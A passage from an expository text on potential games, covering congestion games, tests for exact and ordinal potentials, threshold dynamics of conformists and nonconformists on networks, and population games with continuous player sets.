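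If there are three or more agents and no cross-derivative is zero at an equilibrium, the weighted rule must also hold at that equilibrium, though the weights may differ between equilibria. For any three agents, this means that the influence of 1 on 2, times that of 2 on 3, times that of 3 on 1, must equal the influence of 1 on 3, times that of 3 on 2, times that of 2 on 1. A game can pass these tests and still have no potential, because they apply only at particular points.

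### Congestion games

In the four-commuter example of Rosenthal's potential, each driver used a single road. In his general model, each agent uses a combination of resources, such as a bridge and then a street. Let *c*ᵣ(*k*) be the time that resource *r* takes when *k* drivers use it. A driver's trip time is the sum of these times over the resources on the route.

Imagine that the drivers enter an empty network one after another, and that each writes down how long the trip would take with only the traffic already there, plus their own car. The *k*th driver to use resource *r* writes down *c*ᵣ(*k*) for it, whoever that driver is. If *n*ᵣ drivers end up using *r*, the figures add up to

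*T* = Σᵣ [*c*ᵣ(1) + *c*ᵣ(2) + … + *c*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ)].

The order of entry doesn't affect this total, so we can treat any driver as the last to enter. The last driver writes down their actual trip time, because everyone else is already on the road. *T* is therefore that driver's trip time plus a total for the others that the driver cannot affect. If the driver changes route, *T* changes by exactly the change in their trip time, so −*T* is an exact potential.

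For instance, suppose Ann and Bob both drive over the bridge and then along the high street. The bridge takes 3 minutes for one car and 6 minutes each for two, and the high street takes 2 minutes for one car and 4 minutes each for two. Each trip takes 6 + 4 = 10 minutes, and *T* = 3 + 6 + 2 + 4 = 15. If Ann switches to a tunnel that always takes 5 minutes and joins the high street from there, her trip takes 5 + 4 = 9 minutes, and *T* = 3 + 5 + 2 + 4 = 14. Her travel time and *T* both fall by 1. The high street contributes the same amount to each before and after the switch, because she uses it either way.

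The argument works only if the *k*th driver writes down the same figure whoever it is. In the games Milchtaich studies, agents differ in how bad they find a crowded resource, so the order of entry can change the total and an exact potential generally doesn't exist. For example, if Ann minds sharing either of two roads more than Bob does, his choice affects her incentives more than hers affects his. Milchtaich proved that every improvement path still ends when there are only two resources, so these games still have a generalised ordinal potential.

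Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game, which is the converse of Rosenthal's result. One proof splits each payoff into *P* and *W*ᵢ, then constructs resources that yield each part.

1. For every state, create a resource that an agent uses whenever its own choice is the one it makes in that state. All the agents use this resource together only when the population is in exactly that state. It then pays each of them the value of *P* there, and with fewer users it pays nothing.
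2. For every agent *i* and every combination of choices by the others, create a resource that *i* always uses and that any other agent uses if it departs from that combination. Agent *i* is alone on it only when the others choose exactly that combination. The resource pays *W*ᵢ to a lone user and nothing to two or more.

Each agent's payoffs from the resources it uses add up to its original payoff, and the payoff from each resource depends only on how many agents use it. In the battle of the sexes, this takes eight resources, four of each type. When both people choose opera, the resource for that state gives each of them 3. Column is also the only user of a resource that gives −1, so Column's total is 2.

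"Congestion" is a loose name here, because a resource may give each agent a higher payoff when more agents use it. The construction also needs more resources than the game has states, so it does not simplify calculations. Its value is theoretical, since any result proved for all finite congestion games also holds for every finite game with an exact potential.

### Testing a whole payoff table

For two-agent games, Sandholm gives a test that uses each whole payoff table at once. It subtracts the row average and the column average from each entry, then adds the average of the whole table. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two agents' resulting tables are identical. These steps remove any term that depends on only one agent's choice, including *W*₁ and *W*₂, so if the game has a potential, both tables reduce to what remains of *P*.

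In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both tables end up with −0.5 where the suspects act alike and 0.5 where they differ. In matching pennies, the averages are all zero, so the tables don't change, and each agent's table is still the negative of the other's.

With more than two agents, one applies the test to every pair, for every combination of choices by the rest. Two agents with ten choices each have 45 × 45 = 2,025 possible four-step paths (ignoring direction and starting point), but Sandholm reports a shortcut due to Hino that needs only 81. The shortcut is to put each agent's choices in a fixed order and check only switches between neighbouring choices. These checks are enough because a larger rectangle in the payoff table consists of small squares, and its sum is the total of theirs. Every interior edge appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels.

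Even this shortcut is slow for large groups. If each of *p* agents has *n* choices, it takes ½*p*(*p* − 1)*n*ᵖ⁻²(*n* − 1)² comparisons, or about 50 million for twenty agents with two choices each. The check is unnecessary if the game's structure, such as payoffs that depend only on the number of users, already guarantees a potential.

The same counting shows how special exact potentials are. A game between two agents with *k* choices each has 2*k*² payoffs, all of which we can set freely. If the game must have an exact potential, we can set only the *k*² values of *P*, the *k* values of *W*₁ and the *k* values of *W*₂. One of these numbers is redundant, because adding a constant to *P* and subtracting it from both *W*₁ and *W*₂ gives the same game, so *k*² + 2*k* − 1 free numbers remain.

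| Choices per agent | Payoffs in the game | Free numbers with an exact potential | Equations the payoffs must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| 10 | 200 | 119 | 81 |

As *k* grows, the share of free numbers falls towards one half. But even one equation makes exact potentials rare. If the eight payoffs of a two-by-two game are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy the equation is zero.

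### Splitting a game into parts

A game that narrowly fails the test may still be close to one that passes. Candogan and colleagues make this precise by drawing the game as a network, with a point for every state and a link for every single-agent switch. Each link carries a flow equal to the switcher's gain. They proved that every finite game is the sum of three parts, and that there is only one way to split it:

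- The potential part has a flow that always runs from lower to higher values of some function.
- The harmonic part has a flow that circulates, so that as much enters every state as leaves it.
- The nonstrategic part has no flow at all, because each agent's payoff depends only on what the others do.

A game has an exact potential if and only if its harmonic part is zero. Matching pennies and ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where every win is worth the same, are entirely harmonic. If paper beats rock for 1 point, rock beats scissors for 2 and scissors beats paper for 3, the harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with every win worth 2 points, the average. The potential part gives an agent ⅓ for playing rock or scissors and −⅔ for playing paper, whatever the opponent plays.

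Yildiz's altered Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the split. Its four payoff changes, starting with the first agent's defection from joint cooperation, are 1, 2, −1 and −1, which sum to 1. A harmonic flow in a two-by-two game must be the same on all four links, so the harmonic part is ¼ on each. The remaining changes, ¾, 1¾, −1¼ and −1¼, sum to zero and so come from a potential.

In payoffs, the harmonic part is a small game of matching pennies in which the second agent wins ⅛ from the first if they act alike and loses ⅛ if they don't. Removing it leaves the closest game with an exact potential, as measured by squared differences in payoffs. Neither agent's preferences reverse, and joint defection is still the only equilibrium.

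Candogan and colleagues also show that if no payoff differs by more than ε between two games, every equilibrium of one is a 2ε-equilibrium of the other. This is because an agent's current payoff may be up to ε lower in the other game, and the payoff from an alternative up to ε higher. Here ε is ⅛, so at any equilibrium of the nearby potential game, an agent could gain at most ¼ in the original game by switching strategy. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the split to compute a single score for how near a game is to having a potential, which is zero exactly when the game is harmonic.

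### When only the direction of gains matters

The sizes of the gains don't matter for an ordinal potential, so summing them around closed paths doesn't test for one. *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games* (Voorneveld and Norde, 1996) instead uses weak improvement cycles, which are closed paths on which no switch lowers the switcher's payoff and at least one raises it. A finite game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no such cycle. The game G1 has one, in which three switches raise the switcher's payoff and Column's switch back to the start leaves Column's payoff unchanged.

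In an infinite game, the absence of weak improvement cycles may not guarantee a potential, because some consistent rankings of the states cannot be represented by real numbers. Voorneveld and Norde add a condition on the ordering of the states, which always holds if the states are countable. *A potential approach for ordinal games* works with rankings directly instead of real-valued functions.

*A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (Lakheshar and Rezagholi, 2026) turns the finite condition into a procedure. The algorithm draws an arrow for every switch that doesn't lower the switcher's payoff, then groups together states that can reach one another along arrows. If any arrow inside a group is a strict gain, the game has no ordinal potential. Otherwise it has one, which gives all the states in a group the same value and increases along the arrows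 from group to group. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states and switches.

The same procedure can replace a game that has no ordinal potential with one that does. Lakheshar and Rezagholi give all the states in a group the same value, even if some switches within the group bring gains, and then use that value as every agent's payoff. No agent has to prefer a switch that it disliked in the original game, whereas the closest exact potential game in the sense of Candogan and colleagues may reverse some preferences. However, real differences can disappear. In a game like matching pennies, all the states form one group, so every payoff becomes zero and every state becomes an equilibrium.

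To test how the replacement affects learning, Lakheshar and Rezagholi generated 1,000 random two-agent games with ten choices each. They simulated agents who gradually shift towards choices with payoffs above their current average. Within the time limit, 96.6 per cent of the replacement games converged, compared with 8.6 per cent of the original games when each ran for as long as its replacement. Measured by the original payoffs, the agents ended with an average of 0.76 in the replacements and 0.79 in the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

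Ordinal potentials are common in very small games. If the payoffs of a two-by-two game are independent draws from the same continuous range, each of its four links is equally likely to point either way. Only 2 of the 16 possible patterns form a cycle, so seven games in eight have an ordinal potential, although none can be expected to have an exact one. A ten-by-ten game has far more places for a cycle to occur. Its 100 states divide into 25 separate two-by-two blocks, and an ordinal potential requires that none of them is a cycle, so the chance of having one is at most (7/8)²⁵, or less than 4 per cent.

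## Networks of conformists and nonconformists

Games with random payoffs seldom have a potential, but payoffs in a social network have structure, because each person reacts to a limited set of neighbours and the gains from each neighbour often add up. Ramazi and colleagues studied two kinds of agent in such networks. A conformist takes an action if enough neighbours take it, as people do with social norms and new technologies, and a nonconformist takes it if few enough neighbours do, as drivers do when choosing a road to avoid traffic. They proved in 2016 that any network with only one of these types almost surely settles, whatever the agents' thresholds and whether they revise one at a time or partly synchronously.

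Ramazi and colleagues found the result for nonconformists more surprising than the one for conformists. Conformists reinforce one another's choices, but a nonconformist who switches gives some neighbours a reason to switch away. The theorem also shows that an irregular network, differing thresholds and partial synchrony are not enough to cause endless cycling, even in combination. A population that never settles must therefore have some other feature, such as imitation or a mix of conformists and nonconformists.

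### From payoffs to thresholds

Suppose that Ann has four friends and must choose between two messaging apps, app 1 and app 0. For each friend on the same app as her, she gets a payoff of 3 if it is app 1 and 2 if it is app 0. She gets nothing for friends on the other app. With two friends on each app, app 1 gives her 6 and app 0 gives her 4. With one friend on app 1 and three on app 0, the payoffs are 3 and 6. Ann therefore chooses app 1 if at least two friends use it.

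The same calculation works for any two-by-two payoff matrix. Let *u*₁₀ be what an agent gets from one neighbour when the agent plays 1 and the neighbour plays 0, and define *u*₁₁, *u*₀₁ and *u*₀₀ in the same way. If agent *i* has *N*ᵢ neighbours and *n*ᵢ of them play 1, its gain from switching from 0 to 1 is

*s*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − τᵢ*N*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ = *u*₁₁ − *u*₁₀ − *u*₀₁ + *u*₀₀ and τᵢ = (*u*₀₀ − *u*₁₀)/*s*ᵢ.

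The number τᵢ is the agent's threshold as a share of its neighbours. For Ann, *s* is 5 and τ is 2/5, so she switches to app 1 if more than 1.6 of her four friends use it.

A conformist prefers to match each neighbour and has a positive *s*, while a nonconformist prefers to differ and has a negative *s*, which reverses the rule. For example, an ice-cream seller with four rivals can stand on the north beach (1) or the south beach (0). For each rival on the other beach, the seller earns 3 on the north beach or 2 on the south beach, and earns nothing for rivals on the same beach. Here *s* is −5 and τ is 3/5, so the seller chooses the north beach if fewer than 2.4 rivals are there.

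The number of neighbours playing 1 is always whole, so rounding each threshold up to a whole number *k*ᵢ does not change anyone's behaviour. A conformist plays 1 if at least *k*ᵢ neighbours do, and a nonconformist plays 1 if fewer than *k*ᵢ do. Ann's threshold of 1.6 friends becomes 2, and the seller's threshold of 2.4 rivals becomes 3.

### A potential for threshold rules

If every link works in both directions, so that each agent is a neighbour of its own neighbours, a network of conformists has the potential

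*P* = (number of links that join two 1-players) − (sum of *k*ᵢ − ½ over all 1-players).

When agent *i* switches from 0 to 1, the number of links between 1-players grows by *n*ᵢ and the sum gains one term, so *P* changes by *n*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ + ½. A conformist makes this switch only if *n*ᵢ is at least *k*ᵢ, so *P* rises by at least ½. When the agent switches from 1 to 0, *P* changes by *k*ᵢ − ½ − *n*ᵢ. A conformist does this only if *n*ᵢ is at most *k*ᵢ − 1, so *P* again rises by at least ½.

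Nonconformists make each of these switches in the opposite circumstances, so every switch lowers *P* by at least ½, and −*P* is a potential for a network of nonconformists. In both kinds of network, agents who revise one at a time therefore settle under any fair order of turns.

The ½ makes the size of each step independent of the payoffs. If we use τᵢ*N*ᵢ in place of *k*ᵢ − ½, the function follows the payoffs more closely, because an agent's gain is then always *s*ᵢ times the change in the function. But if an agent's τᵢ*N*ᵢ is 1.999, a switch made when two neighbours play 1 raises the function by only 0.001. Rounding removes such tiny steps without changing anyone's decisions. (If τᵢ*N*ᵢ is itself a whole number, the agent can be indifferent. If it then keeps its current choice, we can use τᵢ*N*ᵢ unrounded for that agent, and each of its switches moves the function by at least 1.)

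The unrounded function also applies when agents have different amounts at stake. If Bob gets 30 and 20 from the two apps where Ann gets 3 and 2, he has the same threshold as Ann, but his *s* is 50 and hers is 5. The function is then a weighted potential for conformists, with weights *s*ᵢ. For nonconformists, its negative is a weighted potential with weights −*s*ᵢ.

Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2019), in *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*, give a potential of this kind for populations in which everyone observes everyone else. Agents choose between −1 and 1, and a switch changes this potential by four times as much as it changes the unrounded one above. They note that the potential was well known for identical thresholds but also exists for unequal ones. They use its negative for nonconformists, and show that a game with both conformists and nonconformists has no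 exact potential.

### At most six switches per link

Suppose the network has *L* links and every agent's threshold lies between 1 and its number of neighbours, *N*ᵢ. At most *L* links can join two 1-players, so *P* is at most *L*. The sum subtracts less than *N*ᵢ for each 1-player, and the *N*ᵢ of all agents add up to 2*L* because each link has two ends, so *P* is at least −2*L*. *P* therefore has a range of at most 3*L*. Each switch moves *P* by at least ½ in the same direction, so the agents switch at most 6*L* times.

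A more careful count reduces this to four. A link between two 1-players adds 1 to *P* and accounts for at most 2 of the amount the sum subtracts, so no link lowers *P* by more than 1 overall. *P* therefore lies between −*L* and *L*.

If 30 agents each have four neighbours, their network has 60 links. The simpler bound then limits them to 360 switches in total, although the network has more than a billion possible states. An agent whose threshold is zero or exceeds its number of neighbours always prefers the same choice, so it switches at most once.

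*Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) covers nonconformists who revise their decisions one at a time, in the same order each round. At least one agent switches in every round until the network settles, so the limit on the number of switches is also a limit on the number of rounds before it settles.

### A square of four conformists

In a square *a*–*b*–*c*–*d*, each agent's neighbours are the two adjacent corners. Agents *a* and *c* have a threshold of 1, so they choose 1 if at least one neighbour is playing 1. Agents *b* and *d* have a threshold of 2, so they choose 1 only if both neighbours are playing 1. At the start, only *b* plays 1. The table shows two possible orders of turns.

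| | *a*, *c* and *d* revise in turn | *P* | *b* revises first | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *b* plays 1 | −1.5 | *b* plays 1 | −1.5 |
| After one turn | *a* and *b* play 1 | −1 | nobody plays 1 | 0 |
| After two turns | *a*, *b* and *c* play 1 | −0.5 | | |
| After three turns | all four play 1 | 0 | | |

In the first order, *a* and *c* each join *b* in playing 1, which gives *d* two neighbours at 1. *b* also has two neighbours at 1 by its turn, so it stays at 1. In the second order, *b* has two neighbours at 0 and switches to 0 before anyone has joined it, which leaves nobody with a reason to play 1.

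Both final states are equilibria, and *P* has its highest value, 0, in each. The potential guarantees that the square settles, but the final state depends on the order of turns. The limit of six switches per link allows 24 switches here, but the longest possible sequence has only four. That sequence starts with *b* and *d* at 1, where *P* is −3.

### Everyone revising at once

The proof fails if linked agents revise at the same time. For example, if two linked conformists, each with a threshold of 1, start with different choices and revise together, each adopts the other's choice. They still differ, so they can swap forever. *Control of network coordination games* (Cao, 2023) gives the corresponding example with two nonconformists. If they start with the same choice, both switch to the other one, so their choices still match.

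The square has the same problem. If only *b* plays 1 and all four agents revise at once, *a* and *c* switch to 1 while *b* switches to 0. In the next round, *b* and *d* each see two neighbours at 1, and *a* and *c* see none, so all four switch. From then on the square alternates between the state where *a* and *c* play 1 and the state where *b* and *d* do.

Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos proved in 1980 that a network with symmetric links and fixed thresholds always reaches a fixed point or a cycle of two states when all its agents revise their choices at the same time. Each agent in these networks therefore eventually either keeps one choice or changes it every round.

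Applying the threshold potential to a network twice the size gives a proof. We give each agent a twin with the same threshold. Whenever *i* and *j* are neighbours, we link *i* to *j*'s twin and *j* to *i*'s twin, and we use no other links. The originals hold the current choices, and the twins hold those from the previous time step.

1. To produce tomorrow's choices, all the twins revise in response to the originals.
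2. No twin is linked to another twin, so the result is the same whether they revise together or one after another.
3. If the agents are conformists, every twin that switches therefore raises the potential of the doubled network by at least ½.
4. The originals now hold yesterday's choices, so they revise next, in response to the twins. The two groups continue to alternate.
5. The potential cannot rise forever, so eventually nobody in the doubled network switches. Tomorrow's choices are then the same as yesterday's, and the original network has reached a fixed point or a two-state cycle.

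Written out, the potential is a function of two successive states of the original network. Let *x*ᵢ(*t*) be agent *i*'s choice in round *t*. Then

*E*(*t*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ(*t*)*x*ⱼ(*t*−1) − Σᵢ (*k*ᵢ − ½)[*x*ᵢ(*t*) + *x*ᵢ(*t*−1)],

where *j* runs over the neighbours of *i*. From one round to the next it changes by

*E*(*t*+1) − *E*(*t*) = Σᵢ [*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) − *x*ᵢ(*t*−1)][*n*ᵢ(*t*) − *k*ᵢ + ½].

Agent *i*'s term in this sum is at least ½ if its new choice differs from its choice two rounds earlier, and zero otherwise. In the square, *E* is −0.5 after the first round and 0 after the second, when *d* plays 1 for the first time. *E* then stays at 0 while the square alternates. For nonconformists every term has the opposite sign, so −*E* rises instead. The step from *E*(*t*) to *E*(*t*+1) relies on links that work in both directions, so one-way influence needs a different argument.

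Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar also double the network in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, but they complete the proof differently. They attach extra agents whose choices never change, so that every other agent follows the majority of an odd number of neighbours. For instance, an agent with two neighbours and a threshold of 1 gets three extra neighbours, two fixed at 1 and one fixed at 0. A majority of five is three, so the agent still needs one of its original neighbours to play 1. They then prove by counting links that every agent in the doubled network eventually stops switching.

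They also show that a network of *n* agents reaches its fixed point or cycle within a number of rounds proportional to *n*², and within *n* rounds if the network is a tree or a ring with an even number of agents. The potential also gives a bound of order *n*² on the number of rounds. The doubled network has 2*L* links, so at most 12*L* switches can occur, and at least one occurs in each round before the end. With *n* agents, *L* is at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

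Their result extends to agents who give different weights to different neighbours, provided that any two neighbours give each other the same weight. Weights may be negative, which covers nonconformists, and agents may count themselves. In the earlier example, three agents who counted themselves and always chose the rarer colour never settled when they revised one at a time. If they revise together, they all choose the same colour after at most one round and then alternate between all red and all blue. The doubling proof still works when agents count themselves, because this only links each agent to its own twin.

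### Why random turns help

Simultaneous revision can cause a cycle only when linked agents revise together. In the square, *a* and *c* are not neighbours, so they can revise together without affecting each other's decisions. A network can escape a cycle if, in some rounds, the linked agents whose simultaneous revisions sustain it do not revise together. Random turns eventually produce such rounds.

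Cao suggests that each agent revise with a positive probability below 1 in each round, as the commuters did when they tossed coins. The square then settles in the next round from either of its two alternating states if only *a* and *c* revise or only *b* and *d* revise. If each agent revises with probability ½, each of these events has a probability of 1/16, so the chance of settling in the next round is at least 1/8.

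The general proof combines this idea with the potential. Suppose *n* agents revise independently, each with probability *p*. In any unsettled state, at least one agent wants to switch, and the probability that it revises while everyone else waits is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The network settles after at most 6*L* successive rounds of this kind, each with a new dissatisfied agent. The probability of such a run has the same positive lower bound in every state, so the network almost surely settles.

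A population that converges almost surely can still take extremely long to do so. For example, 300 ice-cream sellers might all watch one another and prefer whichever beach has fewer of the others. They are satisfied only when 150 are on each beach. If 100 are on the north beach and each seller revises with probability ½ each day, all 200 on the south beach want to move and about 100 do. The north beach then has about 200 sellers, and about 100 move back the next day. To settle from a 100–200 split in one day, exactly 50 of the 200 must revise, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion. If only one seller revises each day, the same population settles after 50 switches.

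### How the two kinds of network differ

Conformists and nonconformists have potential functions that differ only in sign, but their networks can have very different numbers of equilibria. Xia, McAvoy and Su compared the two kinds of network in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*. They generated 50 networks for each setting, most with 30 agents who had four neighbours on average. All the agents in a network had the same threshold, which was 0.26, 0.37 or 0.49 of their neighbours. In each run, the agents started with random choices and then revised them one agent at a time, in random order. Each network had up to 30 million runs.

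The number of equilibria differs most between conformists and nonconformists when 50 agents stand in a line and each has a threshold of 0.37. A conformist then plays 1 if at least one neighbour does. Any conformist playing 0 next to a 1-player therefore wants to switch, so the only equilibria are all 0 and all 1. Nonconformists with the same threshold have 1,221,537 equilibria.

We can reproduce this number by hand. Each nonconformist in the line plays 1 only if no neighbour does. In equilibrium, two 1-players are never adjacent, and every 0-player has a 1-player beside it. Successive 1-players therefore stand two or three places apart. Removing the last two or three places, according to the distance between the last two 1-players, leaves an equilibrium of a shorter line. So if *f*(*n*) is the number of equilibria for *n* agents,

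*f*(*n*) = *f*(*n* − 2) + *f*(*n* − 3).

Lines of one, two and three agents have 1, 2 and 2 equilibria. The formula then gives 3 for four agents, 16 for ten and 1,221,537 for fifty.

This contrast depends heavily on everyone having the same threshold. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 for every second agent in the line, agents who avoided their neighbours' label now match it, so the nonconformists become conformists. But their thresholds are no longer equal. In the middle of the line, agents who play 1 if either neighbour does now alternate with agents who need both, as in the square. This line of conformists also has 1,221,537 equilibria. Adam and colleagues found that the number of equilibria in a ring of *n* conformists can range from 2 to at least 2^(*n*/3), which is 1,024 for 30 agents, depending on the thresholds.

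The relabelling works in any network that splits into two groups with links only between the groups. A network with three agents all linked to one another can't be split this way, because two of the three would have to be in the same group. Xia and colleagues therefore had good reason to vary the number of such triangles. They also varied how unequally links were distributed, from networks where agents had similar numbers of neighbours to those with a few highly connected hubs. The table gives their results, with the time to settle measured as the number of switches.

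| Change in the network | Equilibria: conformists | Equilibria: nonconformists | Switches: conformists | Switches: nonconformists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More triangles | fewer | more | more | fewer |
| Links concentrated on hubs | fewer | fewer | fewer | more |
| Longer paths between agents | more, then fewer | more | more | fewer |

Triangles help a choice spread among conformists because when two friends agree, a friend they share is likely to join them. A tightly knit group of conformists therefore tends to settle on a single choice. Nonconformists in such a group have to divide between the two choices, and they can usually do so in several ways. In the extreme case where 30 agents all know one another and have a threshold of one half, conformists have only two equilibria. Nonconformists have about 155 million, because any assignment of 15 agents to each choice is an equilibrium.

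Hubs reduce the number of equilibria for both types, because many agents have few neighbours apart from a hub and so respond mainly to its choice. But hubs can allow conformists to disagree. Xia and colleagues studied a row of hubs, each with its own followers who have no other neighbours. Eight hubs with five followers each, plus one extra follower at each end of the row, make 50 agents. At a threshold of 0.37, a hub plays 1 only if at least three of its seven neighbours do, so two neighbouring hubs alone cannot make it play 1. Each hub and its followers can settle on either choice, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equilibria. Without followers, the row is a simple line with only two equilibria. This helps explain why conformists have the most equilibria when paths are of medium length.

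Xia and colleagues suggest, as an informal rule, that a network with more equilibria needs fewer switches to reach one, because a random starting state is more likely to be near an equilibrium. For example, a line of five nonconformists who all play 1 can settle after two switches, when the second and fourth agents move to 0. By contrast, if a line of five conformists starts from 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the middle agent may switch to 0, because both its neighbours play 0, and then switch back as the others move to 1. But concentrating links on hubs is an exception to the rule for conformists, since it reduces both the number of equilibria and the number of switches needed.

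The three thresholds provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because the results for triangles test the same decision rule three times. To vary the number of triangles, Xia and colleagues started with rings in which everyone had four neighbours, and rewired the links without changing anyone's number of neighbours. Thresholds of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.49 then correspond to 1.04, 1.48 and 1.96 neighbours. In all three cases, a conformist plays 1 when at least two neighbours do, and a nonconformist plays 1 when at most one does. The thresholds lead to different behaviour only in networks where agents have different numbers of neighbours.

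Xia and colleagues also added one random link to networks that had already settled and counted how many agents changed their choice by the time the network settled again. In most cases, fewer conformists than nonconformists changed. Conformists usually settle on a single choice, and a new link between two conformists who already agree gives neither a reason to switch.

For nonconformists with unequal thresholds, one link can reverse every agent's action. Suppose three agents on the left are each linked to all three agents on the right, with no other links. A left agent plays 1 unless all its neighbours do, while a right agent plays 1 only if none of its neighbours does. The network is at rest when everyone on the left plays 0 and everyone on the right plays 1.

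Linking two of the left agents gives each a new neighbour who plays 0, so whichever gets a turn first switches to 1. All three right agents then have a neighbour who plays 1, and they switch to 0 as they get their turns. This leads the other two left agents to switch to 1, and the network stops changing with all six choices reversed.

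## Very large populations

One new link can reverse everyone's choice in a small network, but in a city with 100,000 commuters, no single driver makes a noticeable difference to a road. Listing every driver's choice is also unmanageable, since even with two roads the number of possible lists has more than 30,000 digits. It is simpler to record the share of drivers on each road and let that share vary continuously. *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (Sandholm, 2000) extended Monderer and Shapley's theory to such populations, using calculus instead of counting.

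### From counts to shares

A population game has a finite list of choices. The state *x* gives the share *x*ᵢ of the population making each choice *i*, so the shares add up to 1. The payoff of choice *i* is a continuous function *F*ᵢ(*x*) of the shares. In the simplest version, everyone has the same choices and the same payoff functions. A state is a Nash equilibrium if every choice that anyone makes has at least as high a payoff as every other choice.

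Suppose commuters choose between two roads, and a share *x* of them takes road A. A trip takes 10 + 20*x* minutes on road A and 20 + 10(1 − *x*) minutes on road B. If nobody uses road A, a trip would take 10 minutes on road A and 30 on road B. The times are equal when 10 + 20*x* = 30 − 10*x*, so the only equilibrium is *x* = 2/3, where a trip takes 23⅓ minutes on either road.

Drivers in this model ignore the effect of their own car. The same mistake kept the four commuters switching forever, but it is harmless here because one car has little effect in a large population. If *N* drivers share the roads, one more car adds 20/*N* minutes to road A, which is 5 minutes with four drivers but about a hundredth of a second with 100,000. The equilibria have two or three cars on road A when there are four drivers, and exactly 200 when there are 300.

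### One function behind all the payoffs

A population game has a potential *P* if the payoff of each choice is the derivative of *P* with respect to the share making that choice:

∂*P*/∂*x*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*x*) for every choice *i*.

For the two roads, we add up the travel time on each road as its share grows from zero to its current level. This gives the summed cost

*C*(*x*) = ∫₀ˣ (10 + 20*z*) d*z* + ∫₀¹⁻ˣ (20 + 10*z*) d*z* = 15*x*² − 20*x* + 25,

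and the potential is −*C*. The summed cost is 25 if everyone takes road B, 20 if everyone takes road A, and about 18.33 at its minimum, where *x* = 2/3. Its slope, 30*x* − 20, is the time on road A minus the time on road B, so it is zero exactly where the two times are equal. (The average trip would be shorter with an even split, so the potential does not measure how well the drivers do.)

The integrals are the continuous version of Rosenthal's sums. Rosenthal's total for *N* drivers on these roads, divided by *N*, has a lowest value of 20.63 for four drivers and 18.36 for 300, close to the limit of 18.33. Sandholm proved more generally, for games with identical, anonymous agents, that if the finite potentials, divided by *N*, approach a smooth function closely enough, the payoffs also converge, and the limit is a population game with that function as its potential. The gap between them must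 shrink to zero, and so must its slope, because a payoff depends on how much the potential changes when one agent is added. For the two roads, the gap is (5 + 5*x*)/*N* and its slope is 5/*N*.

If payoffs are smooth, a function with the right derivatives exists exactly when

∂*F*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ = ∂*F*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ for every pair of choices.

Sandholm's condition, externality symmetry, is that extra people making choice *j* change the payoff of *i* by as much as extra people making choice *i* change the payoff of *j*. Routes through a town meet this condition because they affect each other only on the streets they share, and an extra car slows a shared street equally whichever route it follows. Congestion games with large populations therefore have potentials. Every finite potential game is also a congestion game, but this converse fails for large populations. Sandholm points out that the number of resources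 needed to turn a finite potential game into a congestion game grows exponentially with the population.

### Relative payoffs are enough

Adding people to one choice while holding the other shares fixed makes the shares sum to more than 1, which cannot occur. *Large Population Potential Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives a small example of how this can make the symmetry test misleading. We can interpret the example as a population whose members meet in random pairs and work either on a joint project or alone. Someone who chooses the joint project gets 4 if the partner does too, and 0 otherwise. Someone who works alone gets 3 if the partner chose the joint project, and 2 if not.

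If *x*₁ is the share choosing the joint project and *x*₂ the share working alone, the payoffs are *F*₁ = 4*x*₁ and *F*₂ = 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. Raising *x*₁ increases *F*₂, but raising *x*₂ doesn't change *F*₁, so the game fails the test. Yet the difference *F*₁ − *F*₂ = *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ is the slope of ½*x*₁² + *x*₂² as people move from working alone to the joint project.

Sandholm's 2009 definition therefore requires only that when people move from choice *i* to choice *j*, the slope of *P* equals *F*ⱼ − *F*ᵢ. Under this definition, every single-population game with two choices has a potential, because we can integrate the payoff difference along the line of possible shares. A game with three choices may not have one. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff of rock falls at a rate of 2 as people move from scissors to paper. The payoff of paper also falls at a rate of 2 as people move from rock to scissors,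 as does the payoff of scissors when people move from paper to rock. In a game with a potential, these three rates of change must sum to zero, but here they sum to −6.

Milchtaich (2024), in *Potential in Population Games*, also avoids impossible states. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from playing *x* when the population plays *y*. Then *P* is a potential if, along the straight line from any *y* to any *x*,

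d/d*s* *P*(*sx* + (1 − *s*)*y*) = *g*(*x*, *sx* + (1 − *s*)*y*) − *g*(*y*, *sx* + (1 − *s*)*y*) for 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 1.

In words, the slope must equal what one person would gain by playing *x* instead of *y* against the current mixture. If *y* puts everyone on road B and *x* puts everyone on road A, then *s* is the share on road A and the slope is 20 − 30*s*, as before.

Milchtaich's definition also covers infinitely many choices, and populations in which each driver has their own preferences among the roads. Milchtaich regards Sandholm's original definition as too narrow, because with the usual payoff formulas it excludes games like the joint project, where partners can receive different payoffs. Sandholm's 2009 paper largely answers this objection by proving that whenever a potential exists in the relative sense, we can choose payoffs for the impossible states so that the original definition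 also holds.

### Why the potential keeps rising

To study how the shares move, Sandholm (2015), in *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics*, gives each agent an alarm clock that rings at random times. When it rings, the agent may switch. If agents making choice *i* switch to *j* at rate ρᵢⱼ(*x*), the expected movement of the share *x*ᵢ is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *V*ᵢ(*x*) = Σⱼ *x*ⱼρⱼᵢ(*x*) − *x*ᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ(*x*),

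the inflow from other choices minus the outflow to them. This differential equation is the mean dynamic.

The convergence proof needs only a weak link between movement and payoffs. A dynamic has positive correlation if

Σᵢ *V*ᵢ(*x*)*F*ᵢ(*x*) > 0 whenever the shares are moving.

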